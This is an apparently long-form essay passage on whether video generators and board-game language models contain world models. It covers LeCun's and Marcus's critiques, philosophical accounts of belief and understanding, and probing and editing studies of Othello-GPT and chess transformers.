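Meta claimed that V-JEPA, a version for video, made training 1.5 to 6 times more efficient. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that V-JEPA was nearly 98 per cent accurate at telling physically plausible videos from implausible ones, ahead of a model that predicts pixels. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* (2024) quotes LeCun as calling Sora's approach "wasteful and doomed to failure". The V-JEPA results support his complaint that pixel prediction is wasteful, but they give much less support to his claim that it is doomed, because a rival with more computers can close a sixfold gap in efficiency. LeCun's company also builds the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, just as OpenAI had in Sora.

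A JEPA doesn't necessarily keep track of the key either. If it sees only the picture in front of the chest, it can't predict what the lid will do, and the encoder can lower its error by leaving out the lid along with the wood grain. The loss term that discourages collapse rewards information in general, not information about the lid in particular. Abstraction helps with hidden state only if the system also has a memory of the pick-up and a training incentive to keep it. Jianqiu Zhang (2024), in *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model*, reaches a similarly mixed verdict using Kant's account of how the mind assembles perceptions into a coherent world. Zhang agrees with LeCun about Sora but argues that V-JEPA also lacks a full grasp of objects and their relations.

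### No record of how many wolf pups there are

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues from the mistakes that generators make. In *Sora's Surreal Physics* (2024), he pointed to Sora videos in which a man walks behind another man and disappears, a chair floats, and wolf pups pop in and out of existence. In a follow-up essay the next day, he added a Sora chessboard with three kings and seven squares on each side. He observed that almost any small patch of these videos looks right and that the errors appear only in the whole. He inferred that Sora has no record of how many pups there are, so their number can change as the pixels change.

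In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"* (2024), Marcus contrasted Sora with a physics engine, which keeps a list of objects and their locations, updates it and draws a view of it. He wrote that Sora is "at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks". He also predicted that more data would not fix the problem. The training videos presumably show no men vanishing, so in his view the errors must come from how the system reconstructs the world. When a reviewer found similar failures in the version of Sora released later that year, Marcus took this as confirmation.

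Marcus has since broadened the argument. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. His examples of the failure include a generated video of a chess game in which one player slides the other's pawn sideways across several squares. Marketplace (December 2025) reported that his proposed remedy is for people to program some of the rules of the world into the algorithms.

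Marcus's clips, like OpenAI's, are hand-picked, so neither collection shows how often a generator fails. If a generator handled hidden objects correctly in 99 clips out of 100, a critic could still find a hundred failures to post among ten thousand clips.

Errors in the output also don't show that the model lacks the information. When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no, but in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT made that move. Marcus takes this as a failure to connect words with play. It is also an example of a system producing output that contradicts information it has. Such errors are good evidence that a generator does not reliably *use* a fact, but much weaker evidence that the fact cannot be decoded from it. Good output can also mislead. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding of the World*,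 in Communications of the ACM, reported that language models can perform impressively without a coherent model of a world's rules.

Marcus also complains that nobody can point to a database inside these networks. But no programmer gave Othello-GPT a table of discs either, and it still had a representation of the board that researchers could read and edit. Marcus accepts this as the one solid result he had seen in which a generative system seemed to maintain and use a full model of even modest complexity. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had done the same for a more complicated game, although Karvonen had published his chess experiments the year before. If training on moves alone can produce a usable board representation in one case, the lack of an explicit data structure doesn't show that other networks have no world model. The remaining dispute is about which worlds a network can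 learn and how reliably.

People make mistakes too. In a reply to Marcus's earlier criticism of language models, the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that humans have only messy patterns of thought that approximate a world model when they work well, and that a five-year-old also stumbled over the questions Marcus had put to GPT. Marcus says that world models can be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, but he requires them to be stable. The type of error therefore matters more than whether errors occur. A person may forget whether they picked up a key, but will rarely conclude that a man stopped existing when he walked behind someone.

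### Understanding first, prediction second

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with finite computing resources. Some researchers think such a model should be used to understand the present situation, and they treat prediction mainly as a training signal. Others judge the model by the futures it generates. The paper takes the first view and argues that a physical world model should answer "what is happening, why does it happen, and what will happen?" At the chest, the model should first establish whether the player holds the key, then use its prediction about the lid to check that belief.

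The Shanghai team agrees with LeCun that exact pixels should not be the ultimate goal, but would keep reconstruction as a diagnostic. If a decoder can't redraw the key from the compressed state, the state may have lost it. The team acknowledges that a model can also infer the right state and still draw it badly. Marcus wants people to write in some of the rules, whereas the team thinks internet video already contains object permanence and causal structure implicitly, and that the difficulty is extracting them. The article is a perspective piece and reports no experiment comparing a system built for understanding with one built for prediction.

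Some builders make a similar distinction about their own products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) classes video models, Genie 3 and the company's own real-time generator as "renderers", which people judge by how good their output looks and which have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented much the same lack in Genie 3 as an achievement. Although the two companies agree about what the system lacks, they disagree about how much the consistency of its scenes proves.

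*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) expands the distinction into three levels of model (plausible, controllable and actionable) and stresses that success at one level does not establish success at the next. A plausible model shows a chest opening convincingly. In a controllable model, the lid responds correctly to the button and the key. An actionable model improves decisions, so a robot planning with it would fetch the key before walking to the chest.

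*From language models to world models*, by the innovation lab of the French data-protection authority CNIL, goes further and denies that Sora and Veo are world models, because their videos are fixed and users can't try alternative actions or reason about counterfactual outcomes. That is a good reason not to rely on them for counterfactual questions, but these limits on users don't show what the networks contain.

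### What would count against the sceptics

LeCun claims that realism does not indicate understanding. This claim would be much weaker if, across many generators, ratings of realism correlated strongly with scores on paired clips that differ only in a hidden fact. His stronger claim, that pixel prediction is a dead end, would fail if a generator trained on pixels predicted the results of unfamiliar interventions as well as a JEPA trained with the same data and computing power.

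Marcus's view would be damaged if a system without hand-written rules had a failure rate that fell steadily towards zero as data increased, on scenes that outsiders had chosen in advance. The editing experiment proposed earlier for the chest could also count against him, even while errors remained. If it worked on a video generator, it would be hard to argue that the generator represents only pixels.

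The argument from rare facts is the easiest to test. Researchers could train identical generators on versions of the chest game in which players try the chest in one frame in ten, one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, with the same total number of frames. If accuracy on paired clips were equally high in all three, rarity would matter much less than the loss arithmetic implies. Faults that never appear in the recordings would be a harder test of the understanding-first position. That position would be seriously weakened if generators trained only to predict handled such faults as well as systems designed to estimate the hidden state.

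## The view that a simulator can hold the answers without knowing them

Peebles and Marcus disagree about what a generator contains, but neither position settles whether a network that tracked the key perfectly would know anything about it. A third view, which draws on philosophy and computer science, is that it would not, or at least not automatically.

An ordinary game engine suggests that a fact can be both decodable from a system and used by it without anything in the system knowing it. DOOM's program stores the player's health as a number, subtracts from it when a monster hits the player, ends the game at zero and draws the current value at the bottom of the screen. The number is never wrong, because the player's health in this world is whatever the variable contains. Someone could read the variable, or change it and the game would respond correctly. Yet hardly anyone would say that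 the program believes the player is wounded.

### Information that is not belief

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, makes a similar distinction within the human mind. Native speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, but most can't state the rule that decides it. If the brain stores such rules in some form, they help to produce beliefs about sentences, but Stich denies that they are beliefs themselves and calls them *subdoxastic* states.

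Stich gives two reasons. People can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them, but they can't do this with their stored grammar. Beliefs are also *inferentially integrated*, meaning that almost any belief can combine with almost any other to produce a new one. Stich imagines someone who believes that if a certain grammatical rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. If this person also believes the rule holds, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If their language machinery merely stores the rule, they won't, even though they rely on it whenever they listen to someone talk.

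We can set up the same test in the chest game. The first room has a notice stating that whoever holds the key is heir to the castle. Anyone who reads it and believes that the player has the key will conclude that the player is the heir. The engine checks `has_key` only when the player presses the button, so nothing about the castle follows from its value until a programmer adds another line of code.

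Gilbert Harman counted more states as beliefs than Stich does. He held that only beliefs can take part in inference and that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, so he concluded that retinal stimulations are beliefs too. A game engine's variables might count as beliefs on the same grounds. Stich accepts that perception may well involve inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. Stich also argues that even if psychologists adopted Harman's vocabulary, they would need a new word for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

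Othello-GPT's representation of the board looks subdoxastic by Stich's test. Editing it changes which moves the network predicts, but the network outputs only moves, so the representation can affect little else. A large video generator is harder to classify. Its representation of whether the player has a key might affect whether a chest opens, whether a guard who admits only key-holders lets the player pass, and what falls out when the player empties a bag. An experimenter could edit that representation once and count how many of these scenes change as they should. The count would measure how integrated the representation is, which is a matter of degree. It would not measure conscious access, Stich's other condition, so a generator might fail that condition without its output showing it.

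Another of Stich's examples comes from experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, in which men found a photograph of a girl more attractive after Hess had enlarged her pupils, although they couldn't say what was different. Some might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, but Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief instead of revealing one they already had. If engineers add a module to a generator and train it to report who holds the key, its correct reports raise the same doubt about whether the generator already had the belief, as would a large probe's. This is one difficulty in *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a network to report what it represents internally.

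### Understanding as answering what-if questions

Other philosophers start from what understanding lets a person do. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. "The chest opened because the player had the key" meets this standard because it implies that the chest would have stayed shut without the key. "The chest opened because chests in this game usually do" doesn't, because we can't infer from it what would have kept the chest shut.

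Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) lists the abilities a person needs to understand why something is so. To understand why the chest opened, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They must be able to infer that the lid will open if the player has the key, and to draw similar inferences in similar cases, such as that the lid will stay shut for a player without the key. They must also be able to give the right explanation when told that the lid is open or shut.

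A generator that produces the correct ending in both clips of a pair can do something very like the inferences from key to lid. Nothing in this performance involves explaining an ending or working back to its cause. A user could compensate by running the scene twice, with and without the key, and comparing the results. The user and the generator together would then have answered a what-if question, but the user chose what to vary and worked out what the comparison meant. (Judea Pearl's levels of causal reasoning separate the different kinds of what-if question more finely.)

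Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, apply a similar distinction to language models. They grant these models *instrumental knowledge*, which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has through its abilities, such as giving mostly true and relevant answers to a wide range of questions. They contrast it with *worldly knowledge*, which requires the system to use a world model to grasp what the proposition is about. A world model in their sense preserves the structure of real processes and captures, in an abstract form, what causes what.

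Yildirim and Paul illustrate the difference with GPT-4. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer, a ball on a box, every time. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The shapes and forces are the same in both questions, so a system that worked out its answer from them should give the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases. One pair of questions put to a model from 2023 can't establish much about language models in general, but it shows how a correct answer can fail to generalise.

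They don't think the two kinds of knowledge exclude each other. Prediction might lead a network to recover some of the process that produced its data, as Othello-GPT did, though they call the idea that language models recover causal models of the world "a leap of faith". They caution that Othello is a small world with an exact vocabulary and plentiful training games, advantages that ordinary text may not offer. Even for colours, which have a simple structure and which people write about constantly, one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the distances separating colours in a language model and in human perception.

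Yildirim and Paul expect a network to develop a world model only as detailed as its frequent tasks require, because detailed models take a lot of computation to run. A rough model is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but not to predict its exact path.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject even this modest position. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use such models. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists normally use for what people and animals learn about the effects of their own actions.

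Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction could provide a grasp of what it is to make something happen, which they think people acquire through goal-directed action. Suppose we see lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red repeatedly. We can soon predict the next colour without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence.

The example of the lights shows that a successful predictor can be ignorant of the cause, but not that every predictor must be. If a light had a button that turned it red, a network could predict the next colour from recordings of thousands of randomly timed presses only by learning what the button does. GameNGen's training data is partly like this, because the automatic player began with random key presses. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the network never pressed anything itself, but random presses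 carry the same information about the button whoever makes them. The reply therefore also has to assume that only an agent can turn this information into knowledge. The comparison with maps depends on the same assumption. That assumption may be true, but higher scores on prediction tasks would not be evidence against it.

Raphaël Millière's essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024) examines what "simulate" would have to mean for OpenAI's claims about Sora to be true. One standard comes from the hypothesis in cognitive science that people predict how objects will fall or collide by running something like a rough physics engine in their heads, moment by moment. Millière sees little reason to believe Sora works this way. He leaves open the weaker claim that Sora's internal representations capture some physical properties of scenes, as experiments suggest image generators'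 representations do for depth.

Sora denoises a whole clip at once, so its steps don't correspond to successive moments in the scene. This supports his caution about the stronger claim. If anything in Sora simulates a ball falling, it must do so within this joint denoising.

### Running the rules backwards

Some abilities on Hills's list require working backwards, from the lid to the key. A program that runs a world forwards perfectly may be of little help with this, whichever theory of the mind is correct.

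A program that picks two random three-digit primes and prints their product is a flawless simulator of its tiny world. Suppose it picks 101 and 113 and prints 11,413. If we then give it 11,413 and ask which primes produced it, the program has no procedure for answering. We can only rerun it until it prints 11,413 again, and then look at which primes it picked. There are 143 three-digit primes, which make 143 × 143 = 20,449 ordered pairs, and two of those give the right product. On average we would need about 10,000 runs.

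For primes this small, a few seconds of trial division would be quicker. With 300-digit primes, the program still prints the products almost instantly, but we would need around $10^{594}$ runs, and no known method can factor such products on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues made a general version of this distinction precise in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994). They separate two ways of having a probability distribution. A generator, in their sense, turns random bits into samples from the distribution. An evaluator takes a possible sample $y$ and computes its probability. If the generator is a circuit $C$ that reads $n$ random bits, then

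$$P(y) = \frac{\text{number of inputs } r \text{ with } C(r) = y}{2^n}$$

Producing a sample takes one run of the circuit, but computing that sample's probability may require counting how many of the $2^n$ inputs produce it. Kearns and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some distributions have small circuits that generate samples but no small circuits that compute the samples' probabilities.

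Game-sequence models can both generate games and compute their probabilities. They output a probability for each next move, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole game. Some questions are still hard to answer. To find the probability that a player took the key, given only the end of an episode, we have to either add up the probabilities of all the episodes that end that way or generate many episodes and keep those with the right ending. If the ending includes 30 independent yes-or-no details, each equally likely to go either way, only one episode in $2^{30}$, or about a billion, will match.

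Video generators of the common design have an advantage here because they treat the end of a clip the same way as the beginning. Engineers can train one to fill in the opening frames from the closing ones. Given a closing shot of an open chest, it might then show a player picking up the key earlier. A generator could learn to do this for familiar scenes. But if the clips showed a machine multiplying 300-digit primes, training on millions of them would probably not teach the generator to recover the primes from the product, since that would mean discovering a new factoring method.

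John Conway's Game of Life shows that looking forwards can also be hard. Its world is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules and a starting pattern fix the whole future. We can find out whether a particular cell will be alive after a thousand steps by running the rules a thousand times.

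Running the rules won't always show whether a pattern will ever die out. If it does, the program will eventually show this. If it doesn't, the program may run forever without giving an answer. We can settle some cases by reasoning. Three live cells in a row turn into a column of three and back again, so after two steps we know they will never die out. But no algorithm works for every pattern. We can build a working computer out of Life patterns, so an algorithm that answered every question about their fate would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

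An actual video game runs on a machine with finite memory, so questions about it are decidable in principle. This often doesn't help in practice, since even a 20 by 20 version of Life has $2^{400}$ possible states, or about $10^{120}$. The written chest game has only seven classes of beginnings, and a short program can answer any question about it.

These results refute the general claim that whoever can simulate a world can answer every question about it, but they give no reason to deny knowledge to generators in particular. People can't factor 600-digit numbers either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication. The question about the key is also unlike factoring. If a generator can't answer it, the cause is probably its memory or training rather than a computational limit.

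### Facts that nobody has settled

Sometimes a generator can't answer a question because its world does not yet contain an answer. Suppose the corridor between the key and the chest has a closed door. In a hand-written game, a file usually specifies what is in the room behind it. A learned game engine may have no equivalent, and the contents of the room may depend on random noise that the engine draws only when the player opens the door.

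Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe the same situation for language models in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the user tries to guess it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, such as a mouse. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The preceding text and the activations the network computes from it are identical both times. The difference therefore comes from the random sampling of the last reply, and the earlier part of the game had not settled on one object.

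We can test the room in the same way. We save the frames just before the door opens and run the engine from them a hundred times with different noise. If a statue appears 70 times and the room is empty 30 times, there was no fact about the statue for the engine to know, and the most accurate answer is that a statue has a 70 per cent chance of appearing. If the statue appears every time, its presence is settled in practice, even though no one has seen the room.

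Fixing the noise in advance doesn't quite solve the problem. Some hand-written games also create rooms only when the player arrives, but they use a stored number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same room. A learned game engine's next frame depends on its recent frames as well as the noise, so with identical noise it might show a statue to a player who walked along the left-hand wall and an empty room to one who walked along the right. A fact about a room shouldn't depend on how someone approached the door, so researchers need to vary the player's route as well as the noise.

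Unlike the question about the statue, the question of who had the key was settled by the episode. If an engine opens the chest in 95 of 100 reruns for a player without the key, it is wrong about the game, however well that figure predicts its own next frames. A test that compares a generator's answers only with its own later frames would miss this error. Marking the generator wrong about the statue, however, would penalise it for not knowing something that was never true or false.

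### The simulator and its characters

A generated world may also contain characters who make claims about it. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus proposed treating a language model such as GPT-3 as a simulator and the characters in its text as *simulacra*, the things it simulates. The model resembles a set of physical laws, and a character resembles a person living under them. When a student gets an exam question wrong, we don't say that the laws of physics got it wrong. The same laws also govern another student who gets it right.

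This explains why the same model can seem to know a fact in one conversation and not in another. Training rewards it for continuing text realistically, and a realistic continuation of a confused person's letter contains confused claims. In the chest game, the generator writes what each guard would say rather than giving its own report. A guard who watched the player take the key might say "You have it in your pocket". With a different prompt, the guard might have been asleep at the time and insist that the player has nothing.

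A generator sometimes needs the truth to show a character getting it wrong. Suppose the sleepy guard waves the player past and is astonished when the chest opens. To produce this scene reliably, the network has to distinguish between the player having the key and the guard believing it. A user who heard only the guard would wrongly conclude that the generator had lost track of the key.

The comparison with physics has limits, as janus acknowledges. The laws of physics contain no information about who passed an exam, whereas a language model's parameters store many particular facts, which the model can use for different characters. The distinction between simulator and character is therefore a reason not to treat a character's answer as the generator's, but it doesn't imply that the generator has no knowledge.

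### The reply that abilities are enough

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still think that knowing is just being able to do certain things. Gilbert Ryle took a similar approach in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treating many statements about minds as statements about what people are disposed to do. On this view, we hesitate to say that DOOM knows the player's health because the program can do so little with the number. Suppose we extended it to report the number in words, explain a death, advise a wounded player to retreat, and work out from a trail of blood that someone had been hurt. Each addition would make it harder to say what the program still lacked.

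The classic objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. The machine would converse as well as a person by looking up each reply. If it knows nothing, knowledge must depend on how a system produces its answers as well as how good they are.

Such a table is feasible only for very small worlds. A world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and a computer could easily store an answer for each. A world with 300 such facts has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. So a system of realistic size that correctly answers a broad range of new questions about a large world must be using some of that world's structure. Block's machine shows that a system could in principle have abilities without understanding, but it gives little reason to doubt that a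 real system understands if it has passed a sufficiently broad test.

The breadth of the test matters, so the distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge is useful even to someone who cares only about abilities. GPT-4's perfect score on the ball and the box would have been misleading evidence of how it would perform on the sphere and the cube. If Yildirim and Paul are right, whether a system uses a model of the forces affects how it will perform when the wording changes.

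Suppose a generator passes. It answers questions about the key reliably, in new rooms and new wording, and explains why the lid moved. It describes the statue as undecided when it is. Editing its representation of the key changes both its answers and its pictures. Such a system would have nearly everything Hills requires, and its information about the key would be integrated with the rest of its information in the way Stich describes. For someone who wants to know where the key is, it would not be useful to say that the generator held the answer without knowing it.

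The claim that knowledge also requires consciousness, or purposes of one's own, would survive. Goddu and colleagues would still call the generator a tool, and it would still be doubtful whether the generator meets Stich's condition of conscious access. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace similar disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which suggests that better test scores alone won't end them. But these objections concern what we should call the system, and they give no reason to expect a wrong answer about the chest.

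## Board positions inside models trained only on moves

Whether an internal record of the key counts as knowledge matters only if generators have such records. Models trained on board games offer the cleanest evidence. Researchers can use them to test whether a network records the position, and whether its predictions depend on the position alone or also on the moves that led to it.

### A board that nobody put in

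Li and colleagues tested Othello-GPT on games it had not seen. The version trained on 20 million random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained version. A version trained on human championship games did so in about 5 per cent of positions, but it had far fewer training games, about 112,000.

Memorised games can't explain the low error rate. The researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent. Some test positions could also be reached from the other three openings, but the network receives only moves, so it would have to work out the position to benefit from this.

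The first linear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, only a little better than on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tried probes with one extra layer, and the error fell to 1.7 per cent in the network's seventh layer, or about one square per board. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the improvement must have come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

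Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts Black's moves and White's moves with the same weights, so it benefits from recording whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's turn. To read off "black" from this encoding, a linear probe would have to reverse its weights every turn, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. When the researchers relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent, or one wrong square in every four boards. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, report the same encoding in a model they trained themselves.

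A search for the key could go wrong in the same way. If another character sometimes unlocks the chest, a network might store "this chest will open" instead of "the player has the key". A linear probe for the key would then do badly, even though the network had stored the necessary information.

The edits described earlier show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, and two variations strengthen the evidence. Li and colleagues edited the represented board into positions that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 2.59 errors against the legal moves for those positions before the edit and 0.06 after it. A network that had only learned suitable replies to familiar positions would have learned none for these. Nanda and colleagues erased discs by pushing the activations in the "empty" direction, which cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

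The edits have to start in an early enough layer. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing every layer from the fourth to the eighth. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but too little computation remained for the network's moves to match it.

The network also relies on more than the board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the layers at which a probe could first read the whole board correctly and at which the network's provisional predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the predictions often matched the legal moves before the probe could read the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board in these late positions reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers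 suggest that the network computes the legal moves in several ways, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and uses the board to correct it later.

### Many small rules

An ordinary Othello program keeps one board and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It has to compute the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps.

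Nanda and colleagues traced some of those steps. Empty squares are easy to find because a square is filled once its name appears in the list of moves and never becomes empty again. The first layer copies this information from earlier moves, after which a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some parts of the network use only the current player's moves, and others only the opponent's. The network also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Removing it for one disc makes the network behave more as if that disc had not flipped. The average error, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, falls from 1.69 to 0.49.

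The harder part is working out who owns each disc. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Can (2024) concluded that the network does this with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. To give an invented example, if the player has just moved to F6, F5 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own, then F5 now belongs to the player. The rules of Othello cover every such case at once, but a network working this way needs a separate rule for the same pattern one row down. The probe's reading of a square also rises and falls repeatedly across the layers, as expected if many small rules each added or subtracted evidence.

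The post was an interim report, and its conclusion is a best guess. It does not rule out that the network also has a compact general method. One reader commented that a bag of rules may be close to the best that this architecture can do. Hazineh and colleagues call it surprising that linear probes work even on an Othello model with a single layer, but the result fits the reader's suggestion, because one layer leaves no room for replaying a game move by move.

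Changing the network's board changes its moves regardless of how the network computes that board, so the local rules do not undermine the editing results. But they do suggest that such a network's errors should be concentrated in unusual positions, because a rule for a rare arrangement of discs is seldom used in training, just as a rule about a rarely visited chest would be.

### Chess from human games

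Random games are unusually good training data because they visit strange positions and strategy doesn't make some moves more likely than others. Early attempts to edit the board in the model trained on championship Othello worked poorly, so it was unclear whether networks learn boards only from artificial data. Karvonen suspected that the championship set was too small. He trained two chess models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games that people played on Lichess.

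The larger model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not repeating games from memory. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gave 13 possibilities. They were right for 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with about 75 per cent on an untrained network. The probes worked best in layer 12 of the 16-layer model and layer 6 of the 8-layer one.

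Karvonen then deleted pieces by editing the model's activations. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece, leaving the written moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were moves of the missing piece.

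Part of that gain might have come from the edit merely discouraging the model from moving one particular pawn, without changing the board it was using. But the edited model's moves were legal on the real board only 85.4 per cent of the time, down from 99.9, partly because it now moved other pieces onto the square where the deleted piece still stood. Comparing the legality rates on the real and edited boards shows that at least 6.6 per cent of its moves must have been legal only if the piece was gone. These moves are hard to explain unless the model was using a board without the piece. The edits were not clean, though, because deleting one pawn also made the probe's readings of other pawns less distinct.

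The chess models also encoded an estimate of the players' skill, which helps to predict the next move because weak and strong players choose different moves. A probe could distinguish games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen used this estimate to change how well the model played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger model beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish 16.7 per cent of the time. When he shifted the model's activations in the direction of high skill, it won 43.2 per cent of the time.

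### Two routes to the same position

Even if a network contains a readable board, other things may affect which moves it permits. Checking one move at a time is a poor way to detect this, because rare errors barely lower the average. A model that handled a 100-word transcript of the chest game correctly, but picked OPEN or SHUT at random, would still produce legal next words 99.5 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that language models trained on large numbers of Othello games do well at one-step prediction, but a model with rare errors of this kind could also do well.

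*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two stricter tests. Both use the Myhill–Nerode idea that two beginnings of a sequence share a state when they allow exactly the same continuations. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different beginnings that lead to the same state. When two beginnings lead to different states, the *distinction* test checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations allowed after one but not the other.

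Different sequences of moves in Othello can lead to the same position. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White plays C6 and turns it white again, then Black plays D6 and turns it back to black. If Black's two moves are swapped, so that the order is D6, C6, C5, the disc on D5 again changes colour three times. Both orders leave black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. It is then White's turn, and the only legal moves are C4 and E6.

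A model that has compressed the two beginnings into one state should accept the same continuations after both. A network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above 1 per cent. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one beginning, using only accepted moves, and check whether the model would also accept every move in them after the other beginning. The pair fails if the model rejects even one move.

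For the distinction test, change Black's last move so that the order is C5, C6, E3. White can still play C4 but can no longer play E6. C4 therefore doesn't separate this position from the earlier one at the next move, and E6 does. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after one beginning $s_1$ and illegal after another, $s_2$. The test measures

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{z \in B : \text{the model accepts } z \text{ after } s_1 \text{ but not after } s_2\}|}{|B|}$$

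It also measures precision, the share of the differences the model finds between the two beginnings that are real. In the chest game, a model with poor recall would treat players with and without the key alike. A model that failed the compression test might open the chest for a player who had walked three steps with the key but not for one who had walked five.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the Othello models from Li and colleagues and to models they had trained on routes through Manhattan:

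| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes in simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello model trained on random games comes close to a perfect score. Its predictions for a position barely depend on the order of the moves that led to it, which is good evidence that it summarises those moves as a board position.

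The championship model's score of zero needs careful interpretation because the compression test is severe. One disagreement anywhere in 30 long continuations fails a pair. If a model classified 98 per cent of moves the same way after both beginnings, and disagreements were independent, a continuation of 50 moves would pass only 36 per cent of the time, and 30 of them would almost never all pass. The 1 per cent threshold also affects the two Othello models differently. In a position with ten legal moves, the model trained on random games gives each about 10 per cent, far above the threshold. The championship model has learned that strong players avoid most legal moves, so it gives many of them small probabilities that could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

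Karvonen's chess models estimated the players' skill, and the order of moves can carry information about skill even when the final position does not. A model of real players could therefore correctly predict different moves from the same position, but the compression test would count this as an error.

Vafa and colleagues avoided these difficulties in a further experiment. They let each Othello model play out games, but replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With 1 per cent of moves replaced, the championship model completed only 66 per cent of games without an illegal move, and with 10 per cent replaced, it completed 5 per cent. The model trained on random games completed at least 97 per cent at every rate they tried, up to half of all moves. So the championship model does fail to follow the rules reliably once a game departs from the kind it was trained on, however its score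 of zero is interpreted. The comparison doesn't show whether this is due to the strategic play in its training games or to their small number, since the other model was trained on nearly 180 times as many.

### A map with impossible streets

The Manhattan models help distinguish between these explanations. Vafa and colleagues turned the start and end points of taxi rides from early 2014 into written routes, each with an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest under randomly simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

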